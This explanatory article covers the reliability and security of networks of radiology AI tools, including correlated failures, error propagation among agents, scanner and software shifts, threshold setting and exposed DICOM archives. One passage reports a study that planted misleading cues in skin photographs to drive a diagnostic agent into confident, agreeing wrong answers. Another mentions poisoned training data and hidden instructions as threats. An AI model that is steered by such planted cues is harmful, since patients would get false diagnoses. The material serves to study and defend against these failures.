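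Studies with real patients can leave the same gap. In *Impact of a deep-learning image reconstruction algorithm on image quality*, Greffier, Pastor and colleagues (2025) studied chest CTs from 30 patients with known solid lung lesions, reconstructing each patient's raw data with an older method and with three settings of a Philips deep-learning algorithm. Noise fell by about 29% at "Smooth" and about 50% at "Smoother". Two radiologists rated the overall quality of the deep-learning images higher, and the diameter of the largest lesion didn't change significantly. The team concluded that "Smooth" and "Smoother" could now be used to follow up solid lung lesions.

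That conclusion applies to people reading images of lesions they already know about. Only three of the 30 patients had lesions smaller than a centimetre. Every patient had at least one lesion, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. It also didn't run a detection program on the images. For a hospital with a nodule detector, the 50% drop in noise is mainly a reason to retest the detector.

Greffier and colleagues reconstructed the same raw data in several ways. Their design would suit that test well, because any difference in a detector's output would come from the reconstruction, not the patient. Suppose a hospital used its old and new reconstruction methods on scans containing 200 nodules, and the detector found 180 in both versions, 12 only in the old version, 4 only in the new one, and 4 in neither. Its sensitivity would have fallen from 96% to 92%. The hospital would also need scans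 without nodules to see whether the new images produce more false alarms.

### Ten tools on every scan

Many programs in a radiology department run in parallel, each checking for something different. Suppose ten tools check every chest CT, each for a different condition and each with a specificity of 95%. If their errors are independent, the probability that no tool raises an alert on a scan with none of the ten conditions is 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60. About 40% of such scans would then get at least one false alert.

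If ten tools each give a false alert on 5% of normal scans, the share of normal scans with at least one false alert depends on how much the alerts overlap. If all ten tools always gave false alerts on the same scans, only 5% of normal scans would have any, but each of those would have ten. If the false alerts never overlapped, 50% of normal scans would have one. Whatever the overlap, a radiologist has to deal with 50 false alerts per 100 normal scans.

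Most alerts for a rare condition will be false. If 1% of patients have the condition and the tool has a sensitivity of 90%, then among 10,000 scans it will flag 90 of the 100 patients who have it and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 who don't. Its positive predictive value is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. These errors would not show up as a fault in any single tool, since each one performs as its manufacturer promised.

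Each of the ten tools would need a specificity of about 99.5% to bring the share of normal scans with a false alert back down to 5%. A department could raise the thresholds to try to reach that specificity, but each tool would then miss more disease. The department has to choose the ten thresholds together, and a tool that seems useful on its own may not be worth the extra alerts.

### Several tools on one question

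A hospital can also use several tools for the same task and combine their answers. If three detectors are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right in 0.9^3 + 3 × 0.9^2 × 0.1 ≈ 97% of cases. If they always fail on the same patients, the vote is right in 90% of cases, the same as a single detector.

Real chest X-ray tools fall between these extremes. In *Mind the Tool Failures*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) combined six tools that classify a given finding as present or absent, and tested the combinations on six sets of X-rays. The best single tool had an average accuracy of 74.7%. Because six tools can split three to three, whether majority voting beat that tool depended on how ties were counted. Voting reached 77.6% when ties counted as "absent" and 70.9% when they counted as "present".

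The team then trained a language-model agent to decide case by case which tools to rely on. Training gave it a bonus for correctly overruling a mistaken majority and a penalty for overruling a correct one. It reached 82.2%. Most of the benefit came from the first few tools. On three of the test sets, average accuracy was 70.3% when the agent could call one tool, 77.6% with three and 77.8% with all six. But its average F1 was only 0.578, so it still often missed findings or reported ones that were absent.

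A combination of models can inherit the weaknesses of its parts. Gan and colleagues also tried a fixed rule that used the best tool for each finding. Its accuracy was 80.1% on one of the collections used for training but 49.2% on an outside collection. CheXagent, the strongest single tool on both training collections, had the same accuracy on the outside one. The simple vote with ties counted as "absent" was much more accurate there, at 74.5%. All of these tests used stored X-rays, and the team notes that the method still needs prospective testing alongside people.

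### When components fail together

Radiologists would naturally trust a finding more when two programs agree on it. How much more they should trust it depends on whether both programs could have made the same mistake for the same reason.

Suppose two clot detectors each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 5% of patients have a clot. A flag from one detector is right 49% of the time. If the detectors' mistakes are independent, a scan that both flag shows a clot 94% of the time. Now suppose that 2% of patients without a clot have a motion artefact that causes both detectors to flag the scan, while their other mistakes remain independent and each detector's overall specificity stays at 95%. A scan that both flag then shows a clot 67% of the time. If the second detector is a copy of the first, the figure is 49%, the same as for one detector alone.

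The artefact causes a common-mode failure. Components can share many other sources of error, including a damaged image, the wrong series, an upstream denoiser, or training data. Engineers studied this problem in the 1980s, asking whether separately written versions of a program fail independently.

Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, measured how often two parts of a medical AI agent fail together. The agent had to decide whether lesions were cancer from photographs of skin, not radiology images. The team added a misleading cue to each photograph that pointed to the wrong diagnosis. The agent's tool channel found the five most similar pictures in a reference collection and took their majority diagnosis. Its reasoning channel, a vision-language model, used both the photograph and the retrieved pictures to produce an answer.

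They then compared two versions of the agent that differed only in the order of two steps. One cropped the photograph around the lesion before searching for similar pictures. The other searched first, using the whole photograph shrunk to a standard size. Shrinking made the cue too small for the search model to read reliably, while cropping kept it readable. The table shows results for 344 photographs, averaged over two vision-language models. The first two rows are approximate because they were calculated from the published shares.

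| | Crop first | Whole photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels right | 23% | 19% |
| Exactly one channel wrong | 22% | 46% |
| Both channels wrong and agreeing | 55% | 35% |
| Share of faulty cases that a disagreement check can catch | 29% | 57% |

When anything went wrong in the crop-first version, both channels were wrong and agreed with each other 71% of the time, compared with 43% in the other version. On unaltered photographs, the two versions had nearly equal balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), at 0.772 and 0.766, so ordinary accuracy testing would have given no reason to prefer either one.

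The last row of the table follows from logic and needs no experiment once the other rows are known. With only two possible answers, "cancer" and "not cancer", there is only one way to be wrong. If both channels are wrong, they must give the same wrong answer. The channels can disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Let *s* be the share of cases in which exactly one channel is wrong and *b* the share in which both are. A check that raises an alarm whenever the channels disagree then catches

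*s* / (*s* + *b*)

of the faulty cases. No amount of tuning can raise this, because the check has nothing else to go on.

The same limit applies to two programs that each answer "clot" or "no clot" for the same CT. It doesn't apply if the programs give more detailed answers. For example, two detectors that both raise a false alarm may point to different arteries, and comparing the locations would reveal the conflict. The limit also doesn't apply to a check that uses other evidence, such as a blood test or the record of where an image came from. The percentages are specific to this agent and this kind of tampering, so they can't be used to estimate how often radiology programs fail together.

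Paul and colleagues ran their main test on Brazilian photographs and checked the result on 309 from Argentina. In the Argentine set, both channels were wrong in 49% of cases with cropping first and 31% without, so the order of the steps mattered there too. They also tried blurring and compressing the images instead of planting a cue. Accuracy fell, but they found no clear evidence that it fell more for the agent than for a single model.

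The planted cue affected the crop-first agent more than the model working alone. The team counted stable wrong answers, meaning the model gave the same wrong answer in at least four of five attempts. The cue raised the rate of these answers from 6% to 29% for the model working alone and from 5% to 44% for the crop-first agent. The agent's increase was about 1.7 times as large (39 percentage points compared with 23). The retrieved pictures should have been a check on the reasoning but instead gave it false support. When the team removed the retrieval step, the crop-first agent's rate fell from 44% to 31%.

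More checks of the same kind would not have helped much. The team combined the disagreement check with simple statistics about the image, and let the agent decline to answer when it was still unsure. Stable wrong answers fell from 38% to 16% of the answers given in the whole-photograph version, but only from 44% to 40% in the crop-first version. A program designed to detect this kind of cue caught 87% of the cases where both crop-first channels were wrong, but it would be useless against other kinds of fault.

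*Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025), a chapter on the reliability of AI agents, recommends checkpoints at which a system assesses a result before passing it on, for instance by sending uncertain results to a person. It also recommends cross-checking conclusions with different, independent mechanisms. The chapter is a general argument and presents no measurements. The skin-lesion study supports the advice about independence but casts doubt on checkpoints that rely on a model's own confidence. On the tampered photographs, the crop-first agent's stated confidence still averaged 0.86, although most of its answers were wrong.

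For the woman with the chest CT, a second nodule detector that reads the same thin series is a fairly weak check on the first. Comparing today's scan with her scan from two years ago is a better check, because a fault in today's scan can't have affected the older one. But the comparison can also fail if the archive returns the wrong patient's scan.

### Predicting how far an error travels

Testing every possible fault in every combination of programs would take too long, so a hospital would prefer to test each program separately and then calculate what the whole network will do. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried this with teams of language-model agents that answered general-knowledge questions from text, with no medical images or medical questions.

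The researchers first planted factual errors in the agents' input and measured how much accuracy fell. They tested three language models, with the agents in six arrangements, including a simple sequence, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy. When every agent that read the shared input received the same error, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

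The arrangement of the agents also affected how much accuracy they lost to the shared error. On clean inputs, one of the models was right 38% of the time when its agents were connected in a mesh and 34% when they worked in rounds of feedback. With the shared error, accuracy fell to 8% in the mesh and 28% in the feedback arrangement.

The prediction method, REPA, runs the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and scores how much each agent's input and output change. From many pairs of runs, it estimates how strongly each agent passes on the different kinds of error it receives. It then traces every route from the planted error to the final answer, multiplies the strengths along each route, and adds the results.

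In an invented example with a single kind of error, the archive returns another patient's scan in place of a woman's earlier scan. The measuring program turns an input error of size 1 into an output error of 0.6, and the report writer passes on half of any measurement error, so this route contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The report writer also reads the earlier scan's report directly, which contributes another 0.40, for a total of 0.70. If the measuring program rejected scans whose patient details didn't match, the first route would close and the total would fall to 0.40. The hospital would still have to close the second route, which tests of the measuring program alone would not reveal.

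In tests on new questions, REPA was good at ranking conditions by how strongly errors spread, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 between its predictions and the measured results (1 would be a perfect ranking). A simpler method that related the planted error directly to the final answer, without accounting for the agents in between, averaged 0.47. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for the simpler method. Across ten subject areas, REPA's rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

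Several obstacles make this method hard to use in a hospital. It relies on another language model to score the errors, and that model agreed much better with the reference scores for factual errors than for invented content. Yu and colleagues suggest about 100 measurements per agent, which a hospital might have to repeat whenever a vendor updated a program. The results describe only how strongly a network responds to a planted error. To estimate how many reports will be wrong, a hospital would also need to know how often each error occurs with its own scanners and patients.

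## How performance changes with scanners, patients and software

A program that misses 5% of nodules in one hospital may miss 15% in another, or in the same hospital after a scanner upgrade. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data that developers used to build or calibrate a model and the data it now receives. In a network, one shift can affect several programs at once. If the woman's hospital buys a new CT scanner, its images go to both the clot detector and the nodule detector.

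### Three kinds of distribution shift

Images can differ even if the patients and their diseases stay the same. A breast screening service in north-east Scotland had five mammography machines of one make and model, and four of them received a software upgrade at different times. A commercial AI later read the stored mammograms and recommended which women to recall for further tests. Its recall rate about tripled on each upgraded machine at the date of the upgrade, although the AI itself had not changed. Monthly rates ranged from 8% to 13% with the old software and from 24% to 39% with the new. The first human reader's rates stayed in roughly the same range. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) reports that the upgrade had changed the sharpness of the images, but the difference was hardly visible to the human eye.

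A disease can also be more common in one place than another. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used chest X-rays from several American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). If a model's score is meant to be the probability of pneumonia, a score that is right at one of these hospitals will be badly wrong at the other. Let *p* be the share of patients with the disease where developers calibrated the model, and *q* the share where a hospital now uses it. If the disease looks the same in both places, the correct odds are

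new odds = old odds × [*q* / (1 − *q*)] / [*p* / (1 − *p*)].

An X-ray with a 50% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai would have about a 2.3% chance at the NIH.

The third kind of shift is in the meaning of the labels. During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers took X-rays of infected patients from several collections. One consisted largely of images from scientific papers, which probably showed visible signs of the disease. Another labeled patients positive based on a laboratory test, even if their lungs looked clear. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, point out that a model could correctly learn what "positive" means in the first collection and still do badly on the second.

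The choice of label can change a result. In the NHS breast screening study described earlier, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI on past mammograms. Its sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only cancers found at that screening visit, and 54.1% when they also counted cancers found over the next 39 months.

### Shortcut learning in chest X-ray models

Some models fail in a new hospital because they never learned to recognise the disease. They rely instead on a feature that goes with the disease in their training data but isn't a sign of it, which is called shortcut learning. This happens because training rewards correct answers, however the model reaches them. If most of the X-rays with pneumonia come from one hospital, and that hospital puts a distinctive metal "L" marker on its films, detecting the marker will help the model score well.

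Shortcuts can also arise within a single hospital. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) cites an earlier finding that models for detecting pneumothorax (collapsed lung) did worse on X-rays without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, so the models did worse on the patients who most needed them.

In 2018, Zech and colleagues tested for shortcuts between hospitals, using 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the NIH and Indiana University. A model trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 on new X-rays from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on those from the NIH. One trained at the NIH had an AUC of 0.750 on X-rays from the NIH and 0.695 on those from Mount Sinai.

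A model trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on a mixture of new X-rays from the two, far above either of the other models. But on X-rays from Mount Sinai alone its AUC was 0.805, and on those from the NIH alone it was 0.733. Much of the extra accuracy on the mixture must therefore have come from telling the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues found that a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861, because about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. A network trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray was right more than 99.9% of the time for each hospital.

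To check whether the difference in prevalence was the cause, the team built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. They compared a model trained on balanced data with one trained on data in which pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. The second model did better on new X-rays from those two hospitals but worse on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana results are imprecise, since only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the training sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

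Many developers of COVID-19 models took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources was a shortcut that perfectly predicted the disease in the training data. DeGrave and colleagues trained models in the same way, with 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. These models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

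The team then altered individual features to see what the models relied on. Pasting in the left-right marker typical of the positive source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did. So did moving the collarbones to the top edge of the picture, where they tended to lie in the positive X-rays. Neither using simpler models nor training on positive and negative X-rays from a single region of Spain fixed the problem. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) reported the same pattern of high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on unfamiliar ones. A systematic review covered in *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* concluded that the COVID-19 imaging models of the time had no potential clinical use.

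DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a model on X-rays from somewhere new isn't enough to expose shortcuts, because some shortcuts work in many places. If sicker patients everywhere have their X-rays taken lying in bed, a model that relies on the patient's position will pass the external test too.

### What foundation models have changed

The models in these studies were fairly small networks, each trained for one task. For many newer systems, developers start with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and adapt it to particular tasks. Foundation models are trained on far more varied images, and often on the radiologists' reports as well, so they should depend less on features specific to any one hospital.

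Chest X-ray datasets are less varied than their size suggests. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that one of the most popular, MIMIC-CXR, comes entirely from one medical centre in Boston and contains too many intensive-care patients to represent a general hospital. Another, CheXpert, comes entirely from Stanford. Dataset publishers also shrink the images to save storage space, which can hide small nodules.

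Learning from reports may even add shortcuts. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) notes that the images and text used by a vision-language model can each carry signals specific to their source. A hospital's stock phrases could identify it as reliably as the metal markers in its X-rays.

Few studies have directly tested how foundation models perform under a shift. *From Adults to Children* (2026) compares six of them with two older networks on children's chest X-rays, after the models were adapted to adult ones, and describes their behaviour under this shift as having been poorly characterised. CheXagent, which did so poorly on an outside collection in the previous section, is also a foundation model. Broader training is a reason to expect fewer shortcuts, but a hospital can't assume that a foundation model is free of them.

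### Google's mammography AI in the NHS

Broad training also does not solve the problem of where to set the threshold. Google trained its mammography AI on images from many countries, sites and scanner makers, and the NHS study shows how the AI performed under a shift its designers had expected and planned for.

The retrospective part used mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. The AI found 54.1% of the cancers detected within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was 94.3%, slightly below the reader's 95.2%. Results were similar across the three scanner makers but differed between two models made by Hologic. The AI recalled 6.3% of the 77,840 women imaged on the older Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of the 4,692 imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions. These were different women, so the scanner may not explain the whole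 gap.

For the live part, Kelly and colleagues used the historical data to choose a threshold for each of two London services. Knowing the thresholds might not fit, they planned to review them after two weeks. Cancer outcomes take years to emerge, so they used the recall rate as a stand-in. The AI was supposed to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first human reader, and to create less than two and a half times the usual number of disagreements for another reader to settle.

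| Share of women recalled | First threshold: AI | First threshold: human reader | Adjusted threshold: AI | Adjusted threshold: human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The first threshold was far too low at both services. Adjusting it brought service 1 to the limit of two points above the human reader but left service 2 more than five points above. This was a trial run, but in routine use every unnecessary flag would create work. When the team simulated replacing the second reader in the historical data, reads before arbitration fell by 46% but arbitration reads rose by 60%. A threshold that is too low would increase arbitration reads further.

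The AI's AUC stayed at 0.98 between the retrospective and the live data, measured separately for each breast and with comparable definitions of cancer. The live figure is less certain because it is based on only 73 cancers, but nothing suggests that the AI had become much worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

The team offers several explanations for the change in recall. The live test came eight years after the data used to set the threshold, and services had introduced newer scanners in that time. Human readers had become more specific, especially at service 2, which made the AI look worse by comparison. The mix of women also varied from week to week, and cancer was more common in the second period than in the first.

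### How ranking can hold while the threshold fails

AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it can stay the same when every score moves. Suppose the scores of women without cancer follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of women with cancer follow a curve of the same shape with a mean of 2.9. The AUC is then 0.98. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the women without cancer and about 90% of those with it.

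Suppose a new scanner adds 0.4 to every score. The women's ranking stays the same, so the AUC does too. But the old threshold now flags 95% of the women with cancer and nearly 11% of those without it, which doubles the number of false alarms. Raising the threshold by 0.4, to 2.045, restores the original sensitivity and specificity exactly.

If only half of the women go through the new scanner, their ranking changes a little, because some healthy women on the new scanner move above women with cancer on the old one. Even then, the AUC for all the women falls only from 0.980 to 0.978. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would probably see nothing wrong.

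The Scottish service had a more extreme version of this problem. The AI had an AUC of 0.95 on the service's mammograms, but at the vendor's preset threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of the women. With a new threshold for each version of the scanner software, it flagged 91.4% of the cancers found at screening and recalled 13.0% of the women in the test data, compared with 5.4% for the human first reader.

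The AI's ranking of examinations can also be poor, and changing the threshold won't fix that. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies covering 1.2 million examinations. The average AUC was 0.890, but the 95% prediction interval, the range expected to contain a new programme's result, ran from 0.731 to 0.960. Newer studies didn't report better results than older ones. The team concluded that a programme can't assume it will get the average result and has to test the AI on the women it screens first.

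### One threshold for each scanner

Giving each scanner its own threshold could correct for scores that shift from scanner to scanner. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, using 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme with three scanner models. A commercial AI product scored each mammogram from 0 to 100. For each scanner, the team chose the threshold that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity, then compared the results with those of a single threshold chosen the same way for all three.

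| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all women | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 28 | 74 |
| Flagged at the common threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Sensitivity at the common threshold | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Scanner's own threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Flagged at its own threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity at its own threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |

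Scores on the Philips scanner were about ten points lower on average, even after the team allowed for age, breast density and other differences between the women. With a shared threshold, the AI missed 16 of the 115 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 12 of them on the Philips scanner. With separate thresholds, it flagged almost a third fewer mammograms. It also detected four of the cancers it had missed on the Philips scanner, but missed two on the Siemens scanner that it had detected with the shared threshold.

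The vendor had licensed the AI for all three scanners, but even with a separate threshold for the Philips scanner, its sensitivity there was 77.1%, compared with 94.3% for the radiologists. The AI's scores for women with and without cancer overlapped too much on that scanner, so the ranking itself was poor. Blum and colleagues suspect that the AI was trained on too few Philips images, since a company executive told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic. They suggest that a programme may have to stop using an AI on a particular scanner.

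The numbers are small, with only 35 cancers on the Philips scanner. The team also set and tested the thresholds on the same data, which tends to make results look better than they are. The exact values of 37, 16 and 30 may therefore not suit another programme, or even women screened in the same programme next year.

Separate thresholds also complicate the radiologist's job. A score of 28 is typical of a cancer on the Philips scanner but falls below the threshold on the Siemens scanner. A radiologist who reads images from both, and has learned from the Siemens images that 28 is a low score, could dismiss a cancer on a Philips image.

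A hospital may need finer categories than the scanner model. Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 mammography machines across the UK in 2023 and early 2024. They found seven models, each with two to seven versions of the control software in use. The five screening units with Fujifilm machines each used different image processing. The X-ray dose on Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the maker's standard, and only about a third of those machines used the standard dose. The audit didn't run any AI on the images, so it doesn't show how much these differences affect AI performance. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven features of each mammogram, including the machine version, the X-ray exposure and the force of compression. Such features affected the performance of both AI and radiologists,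 according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*.

Training data lag behind this variety. Developers can be confident that a mammogram is normal only after the woman's next screening visit, which in the UK comes three years later, so the images in even a new training set are several years old. The mix of software is also uneven. In the collection that *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* examines, one combination of software versions on the Lorad Selenia accounts for 45.8% of all studies, while the two versions involved in the Scottish upgrade account for 1.8% and 2.5%.

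In a network, some component has to choose the right threshold for each image. It could read the scanner model and software version from the DICOM header, but Mackenzie and colleagues found that each manufacturer stores its image-processing settings under a different tag. If an upgrade changed the text in that tag, a rule matching the old text might apply a default threshold without warning.

### When the AI program changes

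The AI software can change even when the scanners and patients stay the same. Larsen, Lee and colleagues ran two versions of a commercial mammography AI, Transpara 1.7 and 2.1, on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, 2026). The AI scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer.

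The newer version was better by most measures. Its AUC for cancers found at screening was 0.976, compared with 0.949 for the older version. It gave the top score to 689 of these 737 cancers, 47 more than the older version did. Overall, it gave the top score to 642 more examinations than the older version.

But the update also took the top score away from eleven of the cancers found at screening. The study included another 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screening visits after radiologists had found nothing. The old version gave the top score to 90 of these and the new version to 89, but the update had raised 23 to the top score and dropped 24 from it. A programme that compared only the totals would have missed these changes. All the images came from one scanner model at two centres, so the study can't show whether the update had different effects on different scanners.

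Retraining can also make a model worse at something it used to do well. A network stores everything it has learned in the same set of internal numbers, so adjusting those numbers to fit new images can disrupt what it learned from old ones. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a nodule detector has a sensitivity of 90% on a hospital's old scanner, which handles 70% of its scans, and 80% on the new one. The vendor retrains it on images from the new scanner only. Sensitivity rises to 90% on the new scanner but falls to 82% on the old one, so overall sensitivity drops from 87% to about 84%. Mixing old images into the new training data reduces the risk, if the vendor still has them and is allowed to use them.

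Software that drafts radiology reports may depend on a language model that neither the hospital nor the software vendor controls. Many of these models run on their provider's computers, and the software sends text to them over the internet. If the provider replaces the model but keeps its name, the software's output can change overnight without a new release from the vendor. Even if the new model writes better prose, it may disrupt other programs that rely on the old wording. Suppose the hospital has a program that searches signed reports for the phrase "follow-up CT recommended" and books the appointment. If the new model writes "repeat imaging is advised" for a patient with a nodule, and the radiologist sees no reason to change it, the program misses the recommendation and nobody books the scan. The vendor can often request a fixed version of the model, but only until the provider retires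 it.

An AI can also affect the labels used to train later models. Developers often take labels from radiologists' reports, and radiologists increasingly write those reports after seeing the AI's marks. In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have a faint nodule and the detector marks 60 of them. Radiologists report 58 of the marked nodules but only 20 of the other 40, because they look less carefully where there is no mark. The reports therefore describe 78 patients as having a nodule and 22 as having none.

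If the vendor trains the next version on these reports, the model will learn to treat 22 real nodules as normal lung, including 20 that the detector had already missed. Testing against the reports would hide the problem, because the detector's measured sensitivity rises as radiologists rely on it more. Here it would measure 74% (58 of 78), although its real sensitivity is 60%.

Labels that don't depend on the AI can break this loop. The 39-month follow-up in the NHS study, for example, counted cancers that emerged later, regardless of how readers had judged the original mammogram, and no AI had influenced the original readings. Such labels take years to collect, which is one reason vendors use reports instead.

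### How regulators authorise updates

In the United States, a manufacturer that changes an authorised device must judge whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before releasing the changed device. This process suits devices that change every few years better than models that a company could retrain every few months.

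A predetermined change control plan describes each intended change, such as retraining a clot detector on images from new scanner models. It also sets out a protocol for making the change, which covers the data, the retraining method, the tests the new version must pass and how it will reach users. The plan then assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need to apply again to release an update that follows it. Updates that fail their tests or go beyond what the plan describes can't be released this way.

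A manufacturer could use such a plan to commit to testing every new version on images from each supported scanner, which would expose forgetting, or to describe in advance how it will adjust thresholds for a new scanner model. Kelly and colleagues mention these plans among the regulatory frameworks that should support continuous monitoring of AI tools.

The plan is much less suited to a network of products from several companies. Suppose the woman's hospital buys its nodule detector from one company and its measuring program from another. The first company retrains the detector under its plan, and the new version finds 93% of nodules instead of 90%, passes every test and is released. It also draws a slightly tighter box around each nodule. The measuring program, which measures only what is inside the box, now cuts off the edges and reports the woman's 8-millimetre nodule as 7 millimetres.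 If the hospital's rule is to repeat the scan early for nodules of 8 millimetres or more, she no longer qualifies.

Both companies have followed the rules. The detector's maker tested whether it found nodules, but may not have measured the size of the box. The second company changed nothing, so it had no reason to test anything, and it may not know which detector the hospital uses. The updated labelling should tell the hospital that it has a new version of the detector, but is unlikely to describe the effect on another company's product. Only someone who ran the two programs together on the same scans, before and after the update, would see the one-millimetre reduction.

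## How the network can be attacked and defended

An attacker can deliberately cause many of the failures that scanner upgrades and software updates cause by accident, and can choose which patient to target and when. Ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand money for the key, has repeatedly stopped hospitals from imaging patients. The evidence on attacks using altered scans, poisoned training data or hidden instructions comes mainly from experiments.

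### Archives open to the internet

A program that connects to a DICOM archive gives a short title to identify itself. The title helps to route messages but doesn't prove the program's identity, because it travels unencrypted and anyone can copy it. DICOM also has logins, encryption and digital signatures. However, the standard doesn't require manufacturers to build them in or hospitals to use them (Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*). An archive that uses none of them and is reachable from the internet may let a stranger search for patients, copy their scans or store new files.

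Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, scanned the internet in January 2026 and found 6,646 addresses that seemed to run DICOM. They discarded 2,625 that looked like faulty responders or honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers. Of the remaining 4,021, 3,979 accepted a connection without a login and answered a harmless test message. None of these used encryption, and 1,551 had known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. For ethical reasons the team didn't try to open any records, so the count doesn't show how many systems would have released patients' scans.

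Other counts differ because their methods do. Brüggemann and colleagues found 1,780 DICOM services with login flaws in October 2025. They also found 903 that used HL7's older messaging standard, which carries patient data between hospital systems, and 242 that used FHIR. *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, by TrendAI, which sells security products for such systems, reports 3,627 exposed DICOM servers in late 2025. Only five of them used the network port reserved for encrypted DICOM. The problem is at least a decade old. AuntMinnie's *Unprotected DICOM servers remain a security risk* gives counts of 2,774 for 2014 and 2,782 for 2016, although the researchers who made the 2014 count did not remove decoys.

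Outsiders look for DICOM servers. Brüggemann and colleagues ran a decoy server for nine months and recorded 3,425 DICOM requests. About 87% only tested the connection, and 12% were searches. Some came from companies that index the internet, others from addresses the team couldn't identify. Yaben and colleagues caution that skilled intruders may recognise a decoy and leave, so they would probably do more on a real archive than such logs record.

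The most likely harm is theft of patient data. If the archive also accepts new files, an intruder could place another person's scan in the woman's record, and the measuring program would compare her nodule with someone else's lung. One flaw can also affect many hospitals, since 44% of the servers in TrendAI's count belonged to groups running identical software.

### Ransomware in hospitals

In October 2020, an employee of the University of Vermont Medical Center opened an infected email attachment on a work laptop while on holiday. The malware reached the hospital when the laptop connected to its network. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* (Siochi, Balter and colleagues, 2025) describes how IT staff shut down the internet connection and the electronic record, which also cut off the PACS, email and phones. Restoring radiology viewing took 40 days, and the attack cost an estimated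 $40 million to $50 million.

The same year, ransomware hit a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's referral network, and the affected hospital had to be cut off to protect the others. Its radiologists read images on the scanners' own consoles, wrote reports on paper and stored scans on discs. Afterwards, staff had to send the images to the PACS by hand and dictate the reports again. In a department with AI, if the orchestrator treated these old scans as new, the clot detector might move week-old examinations to the top of the worklist.

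Losing the image archive cuts off every AI program at once and halts much of the hospital's other work. *When all computers shut down* describes an attack that shut down every computer at one teaching hospital. Clinical activity rose by 30% when the electronic record and laboratory system returned, and by 50% when the image archive returned. The hospital was recovering in other ways at the same time, so the archive may not account for the whole 50% increase.

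A cyberattack on one health system can also affect nearby hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) studied 19,857 visits to two emergency departments near a health system that was under attack for a month. Ambulance arrivals and waiting times rose, and more patients left without seeing anyone. A wider attack can look small in national figures. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found no significant change in total NHS activity during the 2017 attack, but admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6% a day.

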